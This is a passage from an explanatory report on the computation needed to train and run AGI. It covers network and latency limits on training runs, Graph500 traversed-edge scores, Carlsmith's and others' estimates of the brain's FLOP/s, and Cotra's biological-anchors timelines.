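Cutting the work into smaller pieces lowers its arithmetic intensity, because the arithmetic in a block of work is proportional to the block's volume, while the data movement is proportional to its surface. Halving a cube-shaped block in all three directions leaves each piece with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data movement. Developers can compensate by enlarging the batch, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment to its weights, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the adjustment.

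Even with unlimited bandwidth, delays would still limit the size of a run, because layers have to run one after another and so do training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with N parameters and L = 100 blocks of layers. Each block takes two matrix multiplications on the way forward and, at best, the time of two more on the way back. They assume that no multiplication, with the communication it requires, can take less than t = 9 microseconds, partly because they measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor. One step then takes at least 4Lt, or 3.6 milliseconds. If the training data is 20 tokens per parameter and each batch has b = 4 million tokens, there are 20N/b steps, and

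minimum training time = 80NLt / b

Setting the minimum training time to three months gives N ≈ 4 × 10^14 parameters. Training a model that size, at six operations per parameter per token, takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, a larger run would take more than three months however many chips it used.

Bandwidth becomes a limit at much smaller runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s in groups of eight, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. Utilisation fell below 80 percent of the single-chip level at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model that uses all its weights for every token, and at 7 × 10^28 for a model that uses only some of them. The 90-day total for Colossus 2, 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, is a sixth of the lower threshold, and the most generous 8-bit figure, 9 × 10^27, is nearly half of it. Data movement therefore need not yet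 hold back a run on the largest site, but it would on a site several times larger with the same kind of network.

Networks have improved since 2024, and Nvidia's racks now use fast links to connect 72 chips instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested fast links between any number of H100s, which raised the lower threshold to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting every delay tenfold raised it only to 10^29, while both changes together raised it to 5 × 10^31. A 72-chip rack goes part of the way towards unlimited fast links, but its chips also do more arithmetic per second and so need more bandwidth. Similarly, arithmetic speed roughly tripled between the A100 and H100 systems while network speed only doubled, so the H100's threshold is slightly lower than the A100's 3 × 10^28.

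The largest uncertainty is how fast the useful batch size grows with the size of the run. The baseline assumes that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the threshold from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. This poorly understood property of the training algorithm moves the limit by five orders of magnitude, more than any of the hardware changes they tried. Cost might well limit runs sooner, since at 2024 rental prices a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would cost over a trillion dollars.

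### Traversed edges and the brain

HPL and HPCG both read memory in fairly regular patterns, while Graph500 tests how well a machine follows connections scattered unpredictably through memory. A committee of supercomputing specialists launched the benchmark in 2010 because, according to Graph500's *The Graph 500 List*, existing tests gave no useful information about data-intensive applications. The machine builds a huge network of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). Starting from one vertex, it visits all the neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, until it has reached everything it can. It repeats this search, which involves almost no arithmetic, from 64 starting points. The score is measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

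Nvidia holds the record on the November 2025 Graph500 list, with 4.1 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). It used 8,192 H100s on a graph with 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges. Fugaku led an earlier list with 2.0 × 10^14 TEPS, about seven times Frontier's score, although Frontier is three times as fast on HPL. The size of the graph affects the score as much as the machine does. A workstation with one graphics card reached 2.65 × 10^11 TEPS on a graph of about 8 million vertices, five times the rate per H100 in the record run.

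The brain also sends signals along scattered connections, so TEPS can be used to compare it with computers without converting neural activity into FLOP. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treated neurons as vertices and synapses, the connections between them, as edges, and estimated the human brain's performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. This was up to an order of magnitude more than the best supercomputers could do at the time. The H100 record is now within that range, near the top.

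The price of TEPS has fallen less than AI Impacts expected. It estimated that a brain's worth of TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, and guessed that the price would drop below $100 an hour within seven to 14 years. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per H100-hour, the record cluster would cost $29,000 an hour, which makes a brain's worth about $1,300 to $45,000 an hour. The price has therefore fallen only fourfold, though a record-setting cluster isn't necessarily the cheapest way to buy TEPS.

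A computer could match the brain's TEPS without doing everything the brain does with its signals. The graph search used to measure TEPS only has to mark which vertices it has visited, whereas synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change as the brain learns.

Estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP/s are also hard to compare directly with a chip's peak speed, because the brain's connections and signals are sparse and the peak is for dense matrices. Some estimates are around 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of one H100's theoretical peak. Suppose one in ten of the possible local connections exists. Representing 10^14 synapses in dense matrices then takes 10^15 entries, mostly zeros, and updating them all 100 times a second takes 10^17 operations per second.

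Skipping the zeros avoids most of that arithmetic, but memory then becomes the limit. At one byte per synapse and one signal per synapse per second, handling the signals would use the full bandwidth of 30 H100s, and storing the synapses would fill the memory of about 1,250. The bandwidth needed would actually be higher, because memory delivers data in blocks and most of each block would be useless. Running many copies of the same brain together would let them share each read, as copies of a language model do, but only while their synapses stayed identical, so the copies couldn't learn separately. Chips that compute inside their memory might reduce the problem.

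All of this assumes that the computer copies the brain's wiring. A program with the same abilities could store its knowledge differently, for example by keeping a short list of the active neurons or replacing a cluster of neurons with one simpler component. The objection is a good reason to distrust the claim that a single chip could run a simulated brain, but it is much weaker evidence about how much hardware AGI would need.

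### Other yardsticks

Bytes moved would be a better measure than FLOP for a model generating text for one user at a time, or for a simulation of a sparse network. It would badly understate what training requires, because arithmetic is normally the limit there. The number of bytes a task moves also depends on the machine, while its number of FLOP is roughly fixed. A chip with more storage next to its arithmetic units moves less data to and from main memory for the same multiplication. Traffic between a chip and its memory is a different constraint from traffic between chips.

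TEPS reflects irregular communication, which the other measures mostly miss. But it leaves out arithmetic, and the score depends heavily on network size and software. Also, nobody measures AI training in edges.

Tokens are closest to what users want, but the hardware time needed to produce one varies. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if each had 128,000. A token from a small model may also be worth much less than one from a large model.

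The testing firm Artificial Analysis deals with part of this by replaying recorded coding tasks and counting how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a set speed. Nvidia claims that its GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on this test, but that result covers only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one speed target. Any count of tokens or agents also requires an existing model, so the test can't show how much hardware a system nobody has built would need.

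For training, FLOP remains the best single measure, at least up to about 10^28 FLOP, where data movement may start to matter. Running a system is harder to reduce to one number. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to bandwidth and to memory capacity, depending on the task and the model. An estimate for running AGI would therefore have to give all three, as well as the number of copies that share one set of weights, since a single copy could leave more than 99 percent of a rack's arithmetic capacity idle.

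## Estimates of the computation a human brain performs

The human brain does all of people's cognitive work, so a computer that could reproduce what it does would be powerful enough to run AGI. But brains don't perform floating-point operations, so their computation can't be measured directly in FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried four ways of estimating an equivalent figure after consulting more than 30 experts. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

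His estimates are for running a system that already has its abilities, not for training one. They count only arithmetic, because he assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy.

### Counting events at synapses

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre and cross synapses to other neurons. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires a spike too. A computer can represent one arrival as a single addition, which gives a simple formula:

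FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The low and high columns below are Carlsmith's ranges, and the middle column is the halfway point on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Result, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

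The FLOP per spike changes the estimate most, by a factor of 100, while the other two inputs each change it by a factor of ten. One FLOP per spike covers only the addition. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave room for other complications. Carlsmith thinks 8-bit precision would be adequate, because studies suggest that synapses and neuron voltages carry at most about seven bits.

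Spikes use energy, so the brain's energy supply limits the average firing rate. In 2003, Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Many older estimates of the brain's computation assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, which alone makes them 10 to 1,000 times higher than they would be with the firing rates Carlsmith used.

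How the program updates synapses affects the estimate more than any of these inputs. The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, the total is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for synapses that are not receiving a spike.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but this calculation may have to run at every step. These are Carlsmith's figures for 10^11 neurons:

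| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in AI networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating one cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to track ion currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's abilities depend on, and he again uses 10^17 as his high figure. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model, which takes much less computation, to reproduce the same kinds of firing pattern.

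The last row is the best evidence for a very high figure. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers, each with 128 channels. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. If every neuron in the brain needed the larger network, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

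Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. It was a single unpublished study at the time, the network had to predict voltages as well as spikes very precisely, and the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. The network's size also doesn't show that a neuron does that much useful computing, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't show that the hurricane can do a supercomputer's work.

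Dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron receives most of its input, arguably can't add much computation. If a nonlinear function takes 10 FLOP, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one such function takes 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten dendritic branches, each with its own function, raises the total to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branch points than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. But this assumes a model that already does computation for every input at every step. In a model that does computation only for spikes, computing the branches at every step could raise the total 100- or 1,000-fold.

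For learning, Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity on both sides take perhaps three to five FLOP. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy. His overall range from counting stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

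### Scaling up from a region that machines can imitate

Another way is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and multiply. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting whether there was an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. In his experience with robot vision, each such detection took about 100 calculations, and he allowed for ten a second:

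10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent neural networks have been trained to predict the spikes that leave it. Scaled up to the million fibres of the optic nerve, one network trained on salamander cells would take 10^13 FLOP/s and another trained on primate cells 10^14, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. The multiplier for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain, because the brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. With these networks and multipliers, Carlsmith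 gets 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

He considers this only weak evidence for a high requirement, because the researchers weren't trying to make their networks small. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process 50-by-50-pixel images. An image classifier can use half as much computation to sort ten much larger colour pictures a second into 1,000 categories, a task that probably includes some of what the retina does.

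He bases his estimate from the visual cortex on that classifier, EfficientNet-B2. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise pictures. His middle case assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits to making up the key numbers, and he compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does much besides classifying images.

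Estimates based on other tasks are lower. In 2019 Eric Drexler estimated about 10^12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10^13 from translation, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^14 from software that locates sounds. The hundredfold spread probably comes more from the difficulty of deciding how much of the brain each task uses than from differences between the tasks.

### Limits from heat and communication

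Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and leaves one, which erases at least eight bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Present multiplier circuits erase some 512 bits per operation, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

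This isn't a strict bound on the computation needed to match the brain, because in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not work in steps that resemble FLOP. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to be higher, mainly because the brain appears to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex carries roughly one bit but uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one.

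The fourth method estimates the brain's computation from its communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts, whose estimate of the brain's TEPS appears earlier, compared TEPS with FLOP/s in a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate and puts little weight on it.

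There is good reason not to convert the brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) into FLOP/s, because the ratio between the two depends on the computer. The H100 cluster that holds the Graph500 record reaches about 5 × 10^10 TEPS per chip. Converting with the chip's 64-bit peak gives 2 × 10^16 to 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, while using its 16-bit peak gives about 4 × 10^17 to 10^19.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and its rivals

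Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had suitable software. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He relies most on the counting method, and finds the case for an estimate below its range stronger than the case for one above it. But the experts he spoke to weren't a representative sample, and he suspects they leaned towards low figures.

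Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), gives a lower estimate. He starts from the same formula, but thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and sees no need for more than one FLOP per spike. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide this by perhaps another 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly instead of simulating neurons. He doesn't justify the size of that factor, but it is why he calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. A single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives 75 percent odds that one PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years making the program efficient.

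His case also depends on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, by comparing part of the cortex with a language model. In 2024 he raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new figure exceeds the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he stands by his odds. He thinks a program that had to store every synapse separately might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

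At the other extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. This is at least a thousand times what the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs and close to what the deep network in the table above needs, so the estimate is plausible only if single neurons do far more computing than the simpler models allow. Its upper end also matches the Landauer ceiling for 8-bit operations, so a brain that actually performed that many would have to be almost perfectly efficient.

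Some of the highest figures are for a different task, whole-brain emulation, which means running a program that copies a brain's structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that this would take 10^15 FLOP/s if the program modelled the average activity of groups of neurons, 10^18 for individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for the chemistry of metabolism and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. At a workshop on the subject, most participants seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and metabolism, where the estimates span seven orders of magnitude.

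Kurzweil's figures differ for the same reason. In 1999 he multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he gave 10^19 as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's personality, because he allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions within dendrites.

The table compares these figures with LineShine's 64-bit speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It also includes a figure Byrnes quotes from the prediction site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts of how much computation human-level AGI will need five years after its first demonstration.

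| Estimate | FLOP/s | LineShine is |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 22,000 times faster |
| Byrnes, conservative upper bound | 10^14 | 22,000 times faster |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2,200 times faster |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 110 times faster |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 7 times faster |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2 times faster |
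| Kurzweil, copy of a personality | 10^19 | 5 times slower |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 45 to 450 times slower |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | 4.5 million times slower |

Using LineShine's mixed-precision score instead would make it 3.6 times faster in every row, which isn't enough to reverse any of the comparisons.

### A million brain-equivalents

If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2's 16-bit peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s equals 1.1 million brains, or about 1.5 million with Epoch AI's estimate from the end of November. One H100 peaks at almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, so these figures are also the number of H100-equivalents. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain gives between 110 million and 11,000 brains, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's upper figure gives about one.

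These figures overstate how many AGIs Colossus 2 could run at once if its chips are not fully used or memory runs short. At 40 percent utilisation, 1.1 million becomes 440,000, and memory could reduce it much further. The chips in SpaceX's filing hold about 115 petabytes, based on the capacity of Nvidia's racks. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the site could store only about 1,150 different brains, but if Byrnes is right that a brain holds 100 gigabytes or less, it could store over a million.

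The division also assumes that a program running at 10^15 FLOP/s can have all of a person's abilities. What a program can do depends on its design and training as well as its speed. Kimi K2.6, the language model from the previous section's example, performs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, far faster than any person writes, it uses less than a hundredth of 10^15 FLOP/s. Fluent writing can therefore take relatively little computation, but this example is little evidence of how much a person's other abilities require.

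### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

Simulations of brain tissue take much more computation than the counting method suggests. In 2013 researchers in Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 percent of the human total, and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, then the world's fourth fastest. One second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. If the neurons fired about once a second and each spike at a synapse took one FLOP, the counting method gives only about 10^13 FLOP for that second. The K computer, with a Linpack speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s, could have done about two million times as much in 40 minutes. The difference went to work the method leaves out, such as updating neurons between spikes, looking up synapses in memory and passing spikes between processors.

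Memory has limited such simulations too. A 2009 IBM simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses filled all 144 terabytes of its supercomputer's memory, or 16 bytes per synapse. Storing the synapses in Izhikevich's simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step instead. At 16 bytes per synapse, a whole human brain would take up 1.6 to 16 petabytes. Colossus 2 could hold that several times over, although fetching the data fast enough to run in real time would be harder.

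A fast simulation wouldn't necessarily have a brain's abilities. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power didn't seem to be the obstacle. The map doesn't show how strong the connections are or how each neuron responds, and a simulation that gets those details wrong can use as many FLOP as one that gets them right.

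Conversely, a program that doesn't copy the brain's wiring would still meet Carlsmith's standard if it produced equally good outputs from the same inputs.

### Is the brain's figure an upper bound?

Byrnes writes that everyone agrees the brain's computation is an upper bound on what a human-level AGI needs to run. Carlsmith explains the idea with a bridge. If the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, a builder knows that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might take far fewer.

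There are good reasons to think that a better design exists. Brains are made of slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in networks of thousands of neurons, so simulating each neuron may be wasteful. The counting method also greatly overestimates the computation performed by Nvidia's V100 chip, whose workings are known. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP each time a transistor switches and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what it actually performs.

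Byrnes gives a similar example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's emulator, designed to imitate the console perfectly, needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while less faithful emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. No one knows how much computation a less faithful imitation of a brain would save. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks, in which case there would be little to save on those tasks.

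The brain doesn't compute in FLOP, so Carlsmith had to estimate how many FLOP would do the work of a biological process. If he left out something important, such as complex computing in dendrites, 10^15 FLOP/s is too low and can't serve as an upper bound on the computation artificial general intelligence needs. The brain may also depend on chemical or electrical processes that are easy for cells to carry out but take digital computers a lot of computation to reproduce.

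Even a correct bound would apply only to someone who knew how to write the program. Byrnes's figure assumes that how to build an AGI of von Neumann's ability has been widely known for about three years. His greatest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect early versions to be inefficient, and give 80 percent odds that AGI will need computation within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate. That interval runs from 10^16 FLOP/s, which LineShine exceeds by a factor of 220, to 10^25 FLOP/s, about 9,000 times the peak of Colossus 2.

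## Training estimates from human lifetimes and evolution

Two estimates of the computation it takes to train an AGI also come from biology. One is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the other is the computation all animal brains performed while evolution produced people. The second is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the first.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used both figures, along with four in between, to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"). Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report on the brain. By transformative she means AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, which, as she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), need not be a full AGI. Her method has three steps:

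1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to design the training run.
2. Lower that requirement every year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how many FLOP the largest training run could afford, from trends in chip prices and budgets. Transformative AI becomes affordable when this rising line crosses the falling one.

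### The lifetime anchor

Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the figure Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough. She allows 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would finish in 12 days. Colossus 2, at 40 percent utilisation, would take 38 minutes.

Developers passed this total long ago. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred lifetimes' worth. The economy isn't growing ten times as fast, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the algorithms developers have had so far.

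Cotra expected as much, and put the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Neural networks already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physical objects that a network would have to learn. Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks training is more like making something than running it. She admits that the factor of a thousand is somewhat arbitrary.

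She then adjusted for nobody having built such a system yet. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If a run of that size could transform the economy, some company would surely have paid for one. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP, which would take the 10^18 FLOP/s machine about 320 years.

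### Three neural-network anchors

Cotra puts 65 percent of her weight on three anchors that combine the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn. She calculates the training total as

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, and D is the number of training examples. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is doing better than another. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for running a company. (A second of experience can take much less than a second of real time, since a computer can run the model faster than a person lives.)

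For F she uses 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient. She estimates from the usual ratio of computation to parameters that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. She takes the number of examples, D, from a scaling law, an empirical rule for how much data a larger network needs. In her version, D grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8.

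She illustrates the formula with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guesses that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. Learning a game takes hours, so she sets the horizon at one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At her 2020 price of a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, this would have cost $200 million, which she thinks could explain why nobody had done it.

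She considers three horizon ranges for the full-sized model. The short range, from one second to 17 minutes, gives a median of 10^31 FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 30 trillion examples. The medium range, centred on about nine hours, gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and the long range, centred on about a year, gives 10^38 FLOP.

The case for a long horizon starts from how slowly networks learn. Cotra argued that, to transform the economy, a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so the model would have to learn how to learn by practising many skills that each take a long time to master. People probably got their ability to learn efficiently from natural selection, which acted over generations lasting months or years.

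Trainers can also shorten the horizon by rewarding a promising step without waiting for the final result, or by having a model work through a long problem as a chain of short ones. Skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota won 20-minute games with a training horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her scenarios, 80 percent of the training examples last one second, 80 percent of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years, which makes the average horizon 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 percent instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

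### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. Natural selection only had to find a good genome, which builds a much larger brain, so perhaps developers could also search for something small. Cotra's genome anchor gives the model one parameter per byte, or 7.5 × 10^8, but still assumes that it runs at a brain-like 10^16 FLOP/s and has a horizon of one to 32 years. The median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

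She doubts that anyone could soon design such a network, since each parameter would have to control over ten million operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary designs. The mouse genome is also about as large as the human one. If genome size were what mattered, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games should have cost only a few million dollars, but nobody had done it.

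For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in animals' nervous systems at any one time. She bases that on nematodes, tiny worms that each perform perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of them alive at once:

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

On these assumptions, nematodes perform more computation in total than today's seven to eight billion people. At 10^18 FLOP/s, all the computation in the estimate would take 3.2 × 10^15 years, about 230,000 times the age of the universe.

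Evolution was probably wasteful, because its populations were larger than the search required and survival depended partly on luck. Cotra still left the median at 10^41, partly to allow for anything she had missed, such as computation inside the cells of early animals. The sum also leaves out the animals' surroundings, which a developer would have to simulate or replace. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms of this anchor and proposes an alternative based on thermodynamics.

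### From anchors to dates

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the right requirement.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Time at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% | 320 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 320,000 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 95 million years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 950 million years |
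| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 3.2 trillion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3,200 trillion years |

Cotra assigns the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She thinks this is unlikely because AI has already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. She estimates that training AlphaStar took less computation than nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history.

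Combined with her trends for algorithms, prices and spending, these weights gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance by 2036 as 2 percent in the conservative version, 18 percent in her best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive one.

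In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then develop everything else. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short horizons more plausible. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed.

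Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Open Philanthropy published, keeps Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, with a median of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Colossus 2 would need 72 million years to do that much computation. Davidson forecasts AGI instead of transformative AI, but his main change is to the pace of progress. In his model, research spending speeds up both algorithms and hardware, and AI takes over part of the research well before it can do everything. His best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The median date is 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model.

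### Does biology constrain the answer?

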